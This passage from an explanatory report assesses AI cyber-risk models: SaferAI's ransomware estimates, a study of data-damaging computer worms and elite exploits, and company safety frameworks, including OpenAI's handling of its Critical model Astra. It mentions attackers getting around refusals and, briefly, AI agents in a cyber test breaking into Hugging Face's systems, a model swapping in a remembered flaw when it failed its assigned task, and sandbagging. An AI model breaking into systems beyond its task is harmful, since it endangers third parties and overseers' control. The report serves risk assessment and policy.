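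The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware against large companies, where the estimated risk fell. The AI estimators' explanation was that unreliable tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found that the estimators' ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which removed the rare large values and lowered the average. It is hard to tell how much of the fall reflects the estimators' reasoning about AI. The change in the ranges may also have hidden some of the increase in the other seven scenarios.

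To find out which factors drive the changes, the researchers used Shapley values, a way of dividing a total among the things that jointly produced it. Because the factors in these models multiply, each one's share comes down to a simple formula:

**share of factor i = log(gain in i) / sum of the absolute values of all the logs**

The gain is the value with AI divided by the value without it. By this measure, in the rough ransomware figures above, the higher success rate accounts for about 60% of the increase from 2025 AI and the extra gangs for about 20%. Once AI has mastered the benchmarks, the success rate accounts for about 45% and the extra gangs for about a third. Across all nine scenarios, no single factor dominated, though attempts per attacker was never the largest.

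According to the summary of the results, uplift was greatest for three steps of an attack: running malicious code, the final damaging action, and getting in. The detailed results add moving between machines and gaining administrator rights. These are five of the 14 tactics, and the shares vary a lot between scenarios, so defenders can't get a firm ranking from them. There was also no clear evidence of ransomware gangs moving on to larger companies. The number attacking small companies grew, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed.

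Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. That seems right, particularly for the eight scenarios with only AI-generated estimates. Comparing the figures with and without AI within a scenario is more useful, because some errors, such as a wrong count of gangs, affect both equally.

### Assumptions that move the totals

Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away money or access. Yet the phishing scenario, which is mostly social engineering, has the largest relative increase from 2025 AI. The estimators must have relied on what they already believed about AI and persuasive writing. Their estimate may still be reasonable, but the benchmark score contributes little to it, and a higher score on hacking exercises would be a poor reason to raise it.

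SaferAI also assumes that every attacker in a scenario uses AI with unrestricted access, either by getting around a company's safeguards or by running an open-weight model. It suggests that later versions could multiply by the probability that an attacker gets such access. That probability should multiply only the increase in harm, since gangs without AI would still carry out their usual attacks. In the rough figures above, 2025 AI adds about $155 million a year. If only a quarter of the gangs could get unrestricted access, it would add about $40 million.

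Treating every step as necessary, by contrast, lowers the estimate. A gang that fails to copy any data can still encrypt a company's files, and the company then has to pay for the recovery. If copying data were optional, 8.4% of attempts would reach encryption in the baseline, compared with 6.4% in SaferAI's version. The calculation also treats each step as either a complete success or a complete failure, so it can't represent an attack that locks half of a company's computers.

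Defenders in these scenarios don't respond. SaferAI justifies this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, which is plausible for small companies but less so for large banks. If better patching halved attackers' chance of getting in, losses with 2025 AI would fall from $260 million to $130 million, and most of the increase over the baseline would disappear.

The best test of these risk models would be to compare their estimates with real losses, which SaferAI has not yet done. Numerical estimates are, in principle, easier to test. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and records of real harm show no increase, reviewers can see that something is wrong, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is hard to refute. But no public statistics isolate the ten or so gangs in the ransomware scenario, so researchers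 would have to model a much broader category of attacks or get private records from insurers and security companies.

### When models outgrow the benchmarks

SaferAI's "current" AI refers to AI as of October 2025. By then, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the 37 Cybench tasks that Anthropic was able to run. In May 2024, GPT-4o had solved 12.5% of the benchmark. On BountyBench, the best agent had found 12.5% of the flaws with three tries at each, but the leaderboard did not yet include newer models.

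By December 2026, leading models have very probably mastered nearly all of Cybench. SaferAI credited the best model of autumn 2025 with solving tasks that take the fastest human team up to about 45 minutes. If that length doubled every 4.7 months, the rate UK AISI estimated for cyber tasks, it would now be about six hours. Only one Cybench task took the fastest team much longer than that. This is a rough extrapolation because SaferAI and UK AISI measure task length differently, but newer models have improved faster than UK AISI's trend. The BountyBench score must be badly out of date too, since models such as Gemini 4 Argon can now find critical flaws without human help. BountyBench has no human times for its tasks, so the same method can't be used to estimate how much of it remains unsolved.

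Once an AI model can solve the hardest task the experts considered, SaferAI's mapping gives the same estimate for that model and every stronger one. The estimate can still serve as a minimum if risk rises with capability and the other assumptions hold. For the small-company scenario, this rough minimum would be close to six times the baseline. But the mapping can't show which of two such models is more dangerous, or how far above the minimum the risk from either one is.

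AI models may solve every task in one benchmark before the other. If BountyBench is the one with tasks left, the estimates for gaining access and for the number of gangs can keep rising while those for encrypting files and for ransom payments stay flat. The totals would then understate the increase, and comparing steps would make the early ones look more important than they are.

A harder benchmark would solve the problem, but it would first need a new round of estimates because the old ones refer to particular tasks. Human experts take eight weeks per scenario, so they would struggle to keep up with new models. AI estimators could answer much faster, but the evidence for trusting them comes from one scenario. SaferAI is working on adding other indicators, including results from cyber ranges and reports of real incidents.

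### Asking about the total directly

In an online exchange with the researchers, one critic questioned whether breaking the risk into parts helps. The alternative is to show cybersecurity experts a new AI model, tell them everything it can do, and ask them to estimate the likely annual damage. The experts would then have much more information than two benchmark scores, which the critic thought revealed little about the likely impact of a model such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

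Experts who answer the broad question can also allow for effects that the multiplication leaves out. Very profitable attacks attract more attackers, mounting losses lead companies to spend more on defence, and governments may step in if the damage becomes severe. The critic thought that effects like these could change the total far more than a better estimate of any single step would.

SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer. A broad question also lets each expert imagine a different scenario, so two experts may seem to disagree about the risk when they are thinking about different attacks. The researchers cited studies from 1988 to 1996 which found that people give better estimates when they break a problem down. They conceded that those studies may not apply here, and that they may lose the accuracy gained from narrow questions when they combine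 the answers.

They also said that narrow questions make it easier for experts to agree. The critic's most damaging reply was that if experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they disagree about how the steps combine, and SaferAI has settled that question for them by choosing the formula. The range of estimated losses is already wide, but it is probably still too narrow because it leaves out this disagreement.

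The decomposition is still useful because defenders can use it to decide which step to block, and evaluators can use it to decide which ability to test next. They can't do this with a single figure for total damage. SaferAI's researchers would like to collect both direct and decomposed estimates and use the direct ones to find where the decomposed ones are unrealistic. They lacked the time and money to do so, but Halstead and Righetti compared the two kinds of estimate in their study of computer worms.

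## Computer worms: estimating damage from a hypothetical test result

Halstead and Righetti estimate how much more damage to expect from computer worms given a test result that nobody had obtained when they began. In this hypothetical result, access to the best AI models lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write an exceptionally powerful exploit within three months. The estimate is roughly $1–10 billion in additional damage a year, though it depends heavily on a few assumptions.

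A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to the next, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each one separately. The study covers only "data-damaging" worms, which encrypt, wipe or corrupt files on many machines, and counts only economic losses. It excludes worms that spy, destroy physical equipment, or rewrite their own code after release. The study focuses on data-damaging worms partly because one skill seemed to matter far more than the others, which isn't true of most serious cyberattacks.

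Righetti had already used the same approach in biology, in GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. The paper starts from hypothetical test results in which the share of science undergraduates who can complete a dangerous laboratory task rises by 10 percentage points with AI. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths or $120 billion in damage a year. Subject experts and forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median ranges, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

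### The record of major worms

Halstead and Righetti use researcher Tom Johansmeyer's list of 21 major cyberattacks since 1998 to find out who would release a worm if they could. Seventeen of the attacks were worms. Thirteen of these appeared between 1999 and 2004, two in 2007 and 2008, and two in 2017.

Lone hackers wrote several of the early computer worms. ILOVEYOU reached about 50 million computers in 2000 and corrupted documents on them. Its author apparently wrote it to prove his skill, and one estimate is that it took one person two weeks. Most worms of that period spread by email and didn't destroy data, but they show that some people will release self-spreading software for little or no gain.

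Security then improved, partly in response. Microsoft introduced better email filters and regular updates in 2003. After it changed the update settings of Windows XP in 2004, the share of users with current software rose from 5% to 90%. Halstead and Righetti conclude that lone hackers stopped releasing major worms because they no longer could, and that many would start again if AI restored the ability.

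The list probably exaggerates the decline. It includes only worms that a public source claimed had caused more than $800 million in damage, and many of the largest early claims came from a security firm called Mi2g. Its figures for yearly damage rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey of American organisations found a 1.6-fold increase. Halstead and Righetti also distrust the dollar figures, but see no reason to think the inflation changed over time. Mi2g's role seems to be a reason, because inflated claims from those years would have put more worms on the list. The decline is still believable, because independent counts show that several early worms infected millions of computers.

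### The leak of 2017

The US National Security Agency had written an exploit for Windows called EternalBlue by 2012, and used it in secret for at least five years. Hackers calling themselves the Shadow Brokers stole it and published it in April 2017. North Korea used it in the WannaCry worm on 12 May, and Russia used it in NotPetya on 27 June. WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours, until a researcher activated a kill switch in its code. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but it also spread through the networks of multinational companies with offices there.

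Halstead and Righetti treat this as a natural experiment. The leak suddenly gave everyone a component that had been scarce, and two very destructive worms followed within eleven weeks, after more than eight years without a major one. They call such a component an "elite exploit" and give four criteria:

- It requires no action by the victim, not even opening an email or visiting a website.
- It lets the attacker run any code on the victim's computer from a distance.
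- It gives that code at least an administrator's powers.
- It works on software used by more than 10 million systems.

A worm that needs people to click on something spreads more slowly, which gives defenders time to warn users. Administrator privileges matter because they can let a worm damage backups as well as ordinary files. EternalBlue met all four criteria. Before Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, about 400 million computers were vulnerable to it.

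The leak may have mattered because North Korea and Russia couldn't write such an exploit themselves, or because they had their own but saved them for espionage, since using one in a worm reveals it to everybody. Halstead and Righetti think that Russia could probably write elite exploits and that North Korea probably couldn't. Either way, such exploits seem to have been scarce even for governments. But both worms depended on the same leak, so they are effectively a single piece of evidence.

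Prices are further evidence of scarcity. Brokers who supply governments pay roughly $1–7 million for an elite exploit, while software that encrypts a victim's files sells for about $1,000. The two worms carried comparable software. If even a small share of the tens of thousands of professional hackers who work alone could write elite exploits, they would presumably sell them, and the price would fall sharply.

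Halstead and Righetti also used Claude Opus 4.8 to sort through 287 previously unknown flaws that attackers had exploited since 2020. They found nine elite exploits, four from 2020 to 2024 and five from 2025. They attributed none of the nine to hobbyists or ordinary lone professionals, although a prize-winning researcher's team discovered the flaws behind one of them. Nobody outside the project has checked this analysis, and it can't include exploits that governments have kept secret.

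The same leak is also evidence that the rest of the work is hard. Anyone could download EternalBlue for free, and presumably many lone hackers wanted to use it, yet none released a comparable worm before most people had installed the patch. Even North Korea's worm, WannaCry, contained many errors. Halstead and Righetti estimate that it took between 3 and 25 months of one person's work, not counting the exploit. If an AI system wrote exploits but didn't help with anything else, most lone hackers might therefore still be unable to build a worm.

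An elite exploit may not be necessary either, since ILOVEYOU spread without one. Reviewers of the study suggested that a worm might combine several weaker exploits, infect computers through popular websites, or use AI to change its code as defenders respond. An AI model that failed a test of elite exploit writing could still increase the risk in one of these ways.

### How much damage one worm could do

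For NotPetya, the study relies mainly on work by the economist Matteo Crosignani and colleagues. Eight companies outside Ukraine reported losses of $1.8 billion, and the economists estimated that these companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion in profits. The $9.1 billion total may be too high, because competitors could have picked up some of the lost sales, or too low, because it leaves out Ukraine, which had about three-quarters of the infections. For WannaCry, Halstead and Righetti estimate between $1 billion and $4 billion.

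Either worm could have been much worse. The number of computers infected by WannaCry was doubling about every 1.2 hours when the kill switch took effect. If the worm had kept spreading at that rate for another 13 hours, it would have infected 444 million computers. At the same cost per computer, the damage would have come to $3.9 trillion.

Halstead and Righetti don't believe this figure. A worm slows down as it runs out of computers to infect and as defenders disconnect their systems. A company that has already stopped work also loses little more when the rest of its machines fail. They give more weight to three hypothetical worm attacks described by the insurer Lloyd's in 2019, which would cost between $85 billion and $193 billion.

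They settle on a range of $10–150 billion for the damage from a major worm today, but the range starts at $1 billion when they explain their calculation and ends at $100 billion when they convert survey answers into damages. A typical value for $10–150 billion is about $40 billion, which is roughly four times the bottom of the range and a quarter of the top. Starting the range at $1 billion instead lowers the typical value to about $12 billion.

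### From the test result to a dollar figure

The calculation uses RAND's five classes of actor, from hobbyists (TA1) to the most capable states (TA5). For each class, capability is the chance that an actor can build a data-damaging worm within a year, and willingness is the chance that at least one actor in the class would release a worm if it could. Multiplying these gives *p*, the chance of an attack from that class:

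**p = capability × willingness**

The chance of at least one attack from any class is:

**P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)**

Each bracket is the chance that one class does not attack, so their product is the chance that nobody does. Simply adding the five chances would count some years twice, because more than one class might attack. The marginal damage is then:

**marginal damage = (P with AI uplift − P without it) × damage per attack**

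This covers only the first major worm of the year. A first attack might prompt everyone to improve their security, or it might inspire imitators, and Halstead and Righetti didn't want to guess which effect would be larger.

The table shows their own median estimates without further progress in AI. The last column multiplies the other three.

| Class | Can write an elite exploit | Can do the rest | At least one is willing | Chance of attack |
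|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1, hobbyist | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| TA2, lone professional | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| TA3, team of ten | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| TA4, capable state | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| TA5, top state | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

TA3 groups have a low willingness to use worms because they fear attracting attention. In 2008 a Ukrainian gang's worm, Conficker, infected about 10 million computers and alarmed so many security experts that the gang never used it for a major attack. North Korea's reason to avoid worms is that other crimes pay better. The WannaCry worm's payment addresses received only about $250,000, while North Korean hackers recently stole up to $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange.

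Combining the five classes gives a 4.2% chance of a major worm each year. At $40 billion per attack, the baseline expected damage is about $1.7 billion a year. This is close to the historical average, which Halstead and Righetti estimate at around $1 billion a year since 2009.

To estimate the effect of the hypothetical test result, we can replace the 0.1% in the TA2 row with 25%. The chance of an attack by a lone professional becomes 0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85, or 1.7%. The chance of an attack by anyone rises from 4.2% to 5.8%, which adds about $650 million a year in expected damage.

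This is less than the published range of $1–10 billion, largely because the 8% in the next column still limits lone professionals. Once AI makes the exploit easy, the rest of the worm becomes the bottleneck. If AI also raised that 8% to 50%, the marginal damage would be about $4 billion, or about $8 billion at 100%. Halstead and Righetti think that an AI model able to write elite exploits would probably help with the rest too, since both depend on general programming ability. An evaluator who tested only exploit writing would not measure the ability that determines where in this range the estimate falls.

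The hand calculation also leaves the other classes unchanged, although a team of ten would presumably benefit from the same AI. The published range comes from simulations that vary every input, and it covers separate calculations based on the authors' estimates, experts' answers and forecasters' answers.

### Who answered the survey

The Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey, which had two waves. The first, in July and August 2025, included 13 forecasters who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments and 8 cybersecurity experts, two of whom answered only a shorter version. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, included 13 forecasters and only 4 experts. Participants received about $700 on average, along with a 16-page summary of the evidence that left out the authors' own estimates.

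The first wave covered capability and willingness over three months, direct estimates of the risk, and the effects of different release policies. The second covered capability and willingness again, but over a year.

A median of four answers can be misleading. The experts' median chance that a TA4 state can write elite exploits was 27%, but some experts put it at 1–5% and others above 50%, so none of them may have believed 27%. The experts were also people the researchers could easily reach, and some had commented on drafts of the study. Unlike SaferAI's experts, they could not discuss their answers and then revise them.

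There was broad agreement that writing an elite exploit is much harder than the rest of the work, and that hobbyists and lone professionals would be willing to attack. Estimates of willingness differed most for the teams of ten. The paper gave a 4% chance that at least one such team would release a worm if it could, while the median expert said 60% and the median forecaster 90%.

Participants also estimated when AI would reach the level described in the hypothetical study. The paper's summary gives median answers of 2031 for experts and 2029 for forecasters, but the body gives 2032 and 2030. The authors now think these dates look too late, given what Anthropic has reported about Claude Mythos.

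### Direct and decomposed estimates side by side

Besides estimating the inputs to the formula, participants estimated the risk directly, first without further progress in AI and then assuming the hypothetical test result. They gave the chance that a single worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026, and the total damage they expected from all data-damaging worms that year. The table shows the median answers. The starting percentages are calculated from the reported increases of 3.5 times for experts and 3 times for forecasters.

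| Direct question | Experts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $10 billion worm | About 12%, rising to 41% | About 5%, rising to 15% |
| Total expected damage | $15 billion, rising to $67 billion | $10 billion, rising to $33 billion |

The two questions give quite different estimates. Halstead and Righetti infer a baseline of $2.4 billion a year from the experts' answers about the chance of a $10 billion worm, and about $1 billion from the forecasters' answers. Multiplying these baselines by 3.5 and 3 raises them by roughly $6 billion and $2 billion, within the decomposed range of $1–10 billion. But the answers about total damage imply increases of $52 billion and $23 billion.

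Halstead and Righetti distrust the direct answers about total damage because the baselines of $10–15 billion are about ten times the historical average. Small worms could account for some of the gap, but probably not much, because worms spread exponentially and so the largest attacks probably cause most of the total damage.

That argument isn't conclusive, because the average damage over a few years without a disaster can be far too low an estimate when most of the expected harm comes from rare disasters. The median forecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in damage in 2026. If that damage is counted as $5 trillion, this possibility adds $5 billion a year to the expected damage, half of the forecasters' median total. Seventeen years without such a disaster are almost no evidence about whether its yearly chance is one in a thousand. The better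 objection is that worms may not be able to cause $1 trillion in damage, since even the worst of the Lloyd's scenarios cost less than $200 billion.

The decomposed answers don't match the direct ones. Putting the experts' median answers about each class into the formula gives a 38% chance of a major worm each year without further progress in AI, and the forecasters' answers give 26%. These are three to five times the chances the two groups gave when asked directly about a $10 billion worm. Part of the gap may arise because some major worms would do less than $10 billion in damage, because different experts answered the two waves, or because multiplying medians gives only an approximate result.

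Even so, 38% looks too high. At that rate, about six of the 17 years from 2009 to 2025 would have had major worms, but only 2017 did. Someone who considers five classes separately may give each a modest chance without noticing how large the combined chance is. Most of the 38% comes from the experts' estimate of a 35% chance that at least one TA5 state would release a worm within the year.

The comparison that SaferAI's researchers had wanted to make helps check both methods. The direct answers suggest that the experts' combined estimate of the chance of attack is too high. The historical damage estimates used in the decomposed calculation raise doubts about the direct answers on total damage. The methods agree better on the relative increase than on the dollar amounts. The answers to both direct questions imply that the hypothetical ability would make worms about three to five times as dangerous.

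### What happens when a quarter of a large class becomes capable

To keep the calculation simple, Halstead and Righetti assume that every actor in a class has the same ability. A capability of 25% then means a 25% chance that all lone professionals can write elite exploits and a 75% chance that none can. This interpretation fits the baseline, where the 0.1% reflects doubt about whether anyone at that level could do it, but not the hypothetical study, which finds that a quarter of these hackers definitely can.

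The formula also has no separate input for the number of actors. That number affects the result only through willingness, because a larger class is more likely to contain at least one person who wants to attack. Halstead and Righetti write in a footnote that a separate input might have been preferable.

Their survey suggests that there are between 10,000 and 100,000 TA2 hackers. Suppose there are 10,000 and that, to take an invented figure, one in 1,000 would release a worm. That makes ten willing hackers. If a quarter of the class can write the exploit and 8% can do the rest, and the two abilities are independent, each willing hacker has a 2% chance of being able to build the worm. The chance that at least one of the ten can is:

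**1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%**

The original formula gave 1.7%. The total chance of a major worm is now about 22%, and the marginal damage is about $7 billion a year instead of $650 million. If there are 100,000 hackers and the same share are willing, 100 would attack, and the chance that at least one of them can is 87%. The marginal damage is then about $33 billion a year.

The answer also depends on what the 8% means. If it expresses uncertainty about whether any lone professional could complete the rest of the worm, rather than the share who could, the marginal damage with 10,000 hackers is about $3 billion.

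Counting individuals may overstate the risk, for two reasons. The study's participants work full-time for three months, and people who would release a worm to show off may lack the patience to do the same. The formula also uses the same damage figure, $40 billion, for a lone hacker's worm as for a state's. A less competently written worm might soon fail, although some survey participants thought that unskilled attackers were more likely to cause enormous damage by accident.

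### Patching and the balance between attack and defence

The marginal damage formula assumes that AI doesn't help defenders, but a software company could use the same model to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Researchers describe the balance between offence and defence by comparing what a defender spends with the least an attacker must spend to have a given chance of success.

A change in this balance doesn't by itself determine whether there will be more or fewer attacks. Suppose AI makes worms easier to build only for the most capable states, which don't want to release one, while software companies use AI to fix flaws that others might have exploited. The balance has shifted towards offence, but the risk may fall. The same shift would be much more dangerous if AI mainly helped lone hackers.

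Halstead and Righetti expect AI to help attackers find flaws and write exploits faster, and to help software companies find flaws and write patches faster. AI can do less to shorten the time users take to install a patch. In data from 2008 to 2014, half of users had installed a patch after about 100 days. People now update faster, and Halstead and Righetti guess that 90% of users of common software install a patch within two weeks to three months. They expect a new AI model to increase the risk of worms for roughly that long after its release.

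A worm can spread widely even if most computers are patched. When attackers began exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, administrators patched more than 92% of the servers within 23 days, which is unusually fast. If the owners of the 400 million computers once vulnerable to EternalBlue had patched as quickly, up to 32 million computers would still have been vulnerable after 23 days. WannaCry infected less than 1% as many.

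In the long term, AI could favour defenders, who can use it to remove flaws before they release new software. Large operating systems get a major update about once a year, so Halstead and Righetti think the benefits might start to appear 6–12 months after a new AI model becomes available. They are unsure whether the total risk would then fall, partly because nobody knows how many serious flaws remain for attackers to find.

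### Three release policies

The estimates so far assume that the developer releases the model's weights to everyone, without safeguards. In the first wave of the survey, participants compared this with two alternatives.

- **Restricted access:** The developer keeps the model on its own servers, trains it to refuse requests for exploits, and tries to block attempts to get around the refusals.
- **A head start for defenders:** Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted security testers get an unrestricted version. Four months later, the developer releases the weights to everyone.

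The median expert and the median forecaster thought that either alternative policy would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm. Individual experts and forecasters disagreed widely about how much, and some thought the effect would be small. They also reached no consensus on which policy was better.

Participants expected restricted access to stop mainly hobbyists and lone professionals. The survey's definition of the policy almost guarantees this. Under it, five testers can't find a general way around the safeguards in a week, but ten can in two months. A TA3 group has about ten experienced people and several months, so it could probably do the same. Participants also worried that a skilled group might steal the model and sell exploits to everyone else.

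Some participants thought a four-month head start was too short, and a figure in the survey materials supports them. In 2021, software companies took an average of 52 days to fix serious flaws reported by Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws. Most users then take another two weeks to three months to install the patch, so the whole process takes roughly 66 to 142 days, while the head start is about 120 days. Defenders might close a flaw in time if they found it on the first day, but probably not if they found it in the third month, unless AI also made fixing it much faster.

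Restricting access to a model is also less effective if attackers can use a good open-weight model instead. The survey excluded this possibility by asking participants to imagine that open-weight models hadn't improved meaningfully since August 2024. Elsewhere in the study, Halstead and Righetti put open models about six months behind the best ones. If that gap persists, one company's restrictions can only briefly delay attackers' access to an ability. This is one reason Halstead and Righetti suggest that developers count only the harm expected in the first 6–12 months when deciding which abilities require safeguards.

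## Company safety frameworks and laws: turning risk models into thresholds

Halstead and Righetti estimated the consequences of a test result that nobody had yet obtained. A company whose model produces such a result has to act on it, and most leading AI developers have written safety frameworks that set out in advance what they would do. Each framework lists the risks the company watches for, the level of ability at which it will add safeguards, and the people who decide whether a model has reached that level.

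### From a pathway to a threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how members of the industry body, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, turn risk models into thresholds. A company usually starts with a disaster, such as another NotPetya, and works out who might cause it, how, and against which targets. It then looks for the steps where most attackers fail today and considers where an AI model would help them most. The company tests its models for the abilities needed at those steps and decides how much ability it will accept before adding safeguards.

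A company could derive such a rule from Halstead and Righetti's risk model. They found that the bottleneck for a worm is the exploit, so a company could promise to add safeguards before releasing any model that lets lone professionals write elite exploits. An evaluator could then test exploit writing without estimating how many hackers want to attack or what a worm would cost. But the choice of rule still depends on those estimates, and if they are wrong, the company may test the wrong ability or act too late.

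Most company frameworks use capability thresholds like this one for cyberattacks. The Forum compares them with three alternatives. A compute threshold is based on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A risk threshold sets the likelihood or severity of harm that the company won't accept, which is more direct but hard to estimate. An outcome threshold is based on how far the model would bring someone towards a specified disaster.

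The members' cyber thresholds mostly concern two abilities: helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out complete attacks without human help. Most barely cover help for attackers who are already skilled, who the Forum notes could do the most harm. The worm study suggests that this omission matters. In its simplest calculation, if AI raised the chance that TA4 states can write elite exploits from 33% to 100%, the yearly chance of a major worm would rise from 4.2% to 6.8%, adding about $1 billion in expected damage. The hypothetical result for lone professionals added $650 million in the same calculation.

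Matching the risk model to a test is often the weakest part. The Forum suggests mapping each risk model to benchmark scores, such as those on SWE-bench Verified. That benchmark tests whether a model can fix bugs in ordinary software, so it is a distant proxy for the ability to carry out an attack. The Forum advises companies to combine several kinds of evidence, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination is enough to show a model has crossed a threshold.

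### OpenAI's rules for High and Critical models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how one company does this. It concerns "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks an ability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the ability to severe harm.
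- Measurable: tests can follow the ability closely enough to indicate the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the scale in the definition.
- Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no advanced AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly prevent it once the process has begun.

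The fourth criterion compares every model with the tools of 2021 instead of with the previous release. This largely avoids the problem, described in the first section, of successive releases that each add little risk but together add a lot.

OpenAI's one exception is that it may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable ones. It must judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

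The requirement that a risk be measurable makes sense in a document built around tests, but it is harder to defend because a serious risk can fall outside the main rules if nobody has a good test for it. OpenAI puts abilities that pose such risks in a separate group for further research. The group includes sandbagging and the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction.

Cybersecurity meets all five criteria, in OpenAI's judgement, and has two thresholds.

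| Level | Ability | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and use of practically important flaws | Protect the model from theft; add safeguards against misuse before outside release, and against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
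| Critical | Without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that are good enough for this level |

The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold vague and objects that AI could help human attackers enormously before it automates anything. OpenAI's wording may cover this case, because the word "including" introduces automation as an example, but the company would still have to decide how much help counts as removing a bottleneck.

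It is also unclear how the High threshold relates to severe harm. At this level, OpenAI says it is worried about a larger volume of existing attacks. SaferAI roughly estimated that losses in its ransomware scenario would be $590 million a year once AI had mastered the benchmarks. It would take more than 300 categories of attack that size to reach $200 billion in a year. OpenAI may have other pathways in mind, such as an attack on its own safeguards, but its framework contains no estimate linking High capability to damage on that scale.

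An internal group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews and approves the risk models behind the thresholds. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and chooses in advance what score on each would suggest that the model may have crossed a threshold. The group reads the results, can request a deeper investigation, and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. The group may consult outside experts, but OpenAI can build the risk model, set the threshold, run the tests and judge the results without them.

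### How OpenAI applied the rules to Astra

OpenAI had some warning that its models were approaching the thresholds. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that scores on a capture-the-flag test rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach High. It first treated a model as High in February 2026 and designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September.

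OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working exploits. Part of that score may come from memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws while doing it.

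In expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. This is strong evidence of the ability that the Critical threshold describes. But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI presumably judged that Astra could succeed against other targets too.

The rule about halting development was harder to apply. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI promised a revision and described several partial pauses. It had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after AI agents in a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, while smaller runs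 continued under tighter controls. OpenAI also stopped work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, although Astra was not involved in the break-in.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it designated Astra as Critical, and released the model on 3 September. The model's system card still used the thresholds from 2025. OpenAI says it put the new requirements in place before restarting and that Astra's safeguards are sufficient for release. An outsider can't easily check whether OpenAI met the original rule, because the 2025 framework doesn't define what safeguards for a Critical model must achieve.

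### Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic

The Forum's report reproduces its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. The table summarises three of them. Companies revise these documents often, so the versions in force in December 2026 may differ.

| Company | Cyber threshold | What the company has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | How much harm to expect, and how much is severe |
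| Meta | Three outcomes: automated takeover of a well-protected company network; automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical unknown flaws before defenders can patch them; widespread economic damage from large-scale scams | How far the model brings someone towards each outcome |
| Anthropic | The ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | How much enhancement is significant |

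The Frontier Model Forum classifies Google's threshold as a capability threshold, but applying it requires a risk model because "additional expected harm" depends on how many people attack and what they damage. This may be why Google estimated the cost of each phase of past attacks before it assessed Gemini 3 Pro.

Meta starts from the outcomes it wants to prevent and describes threat scenarios that could lead to them. Its list includes scams, which a threshold based on finding software flaws would miss. This is an advantage because SaferAI estimated the largest relative increase in risk for an amateur phisher. However, scams are difficult to test. Evaluators can build a simulated company network and see whether a model takes it over, but they can't safely reproduce widespread economic damage from fraud.

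The Forum says that all its members' frameworks, including Anthropic's, identify advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but GovAI reports that Anthropic's 2026 policy leaves out cyber threats. The most likely explanation is that they describe different versions, since the Forum's table gives the text as of January.

Even the January entry seems to have had less force than OpenAI's thresholds. It names an ability but no corresponding level of safeguards, and when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 the following month, its claims about what the model couldn't do covered weapons and automated AI research rather than cyber. A company can still act on cyber risks that its policy leaves out, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. But without a published threshold, outsiders couldn't have predicted that decision or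 known what result would trigger the next one.

### How complete the frameworks are

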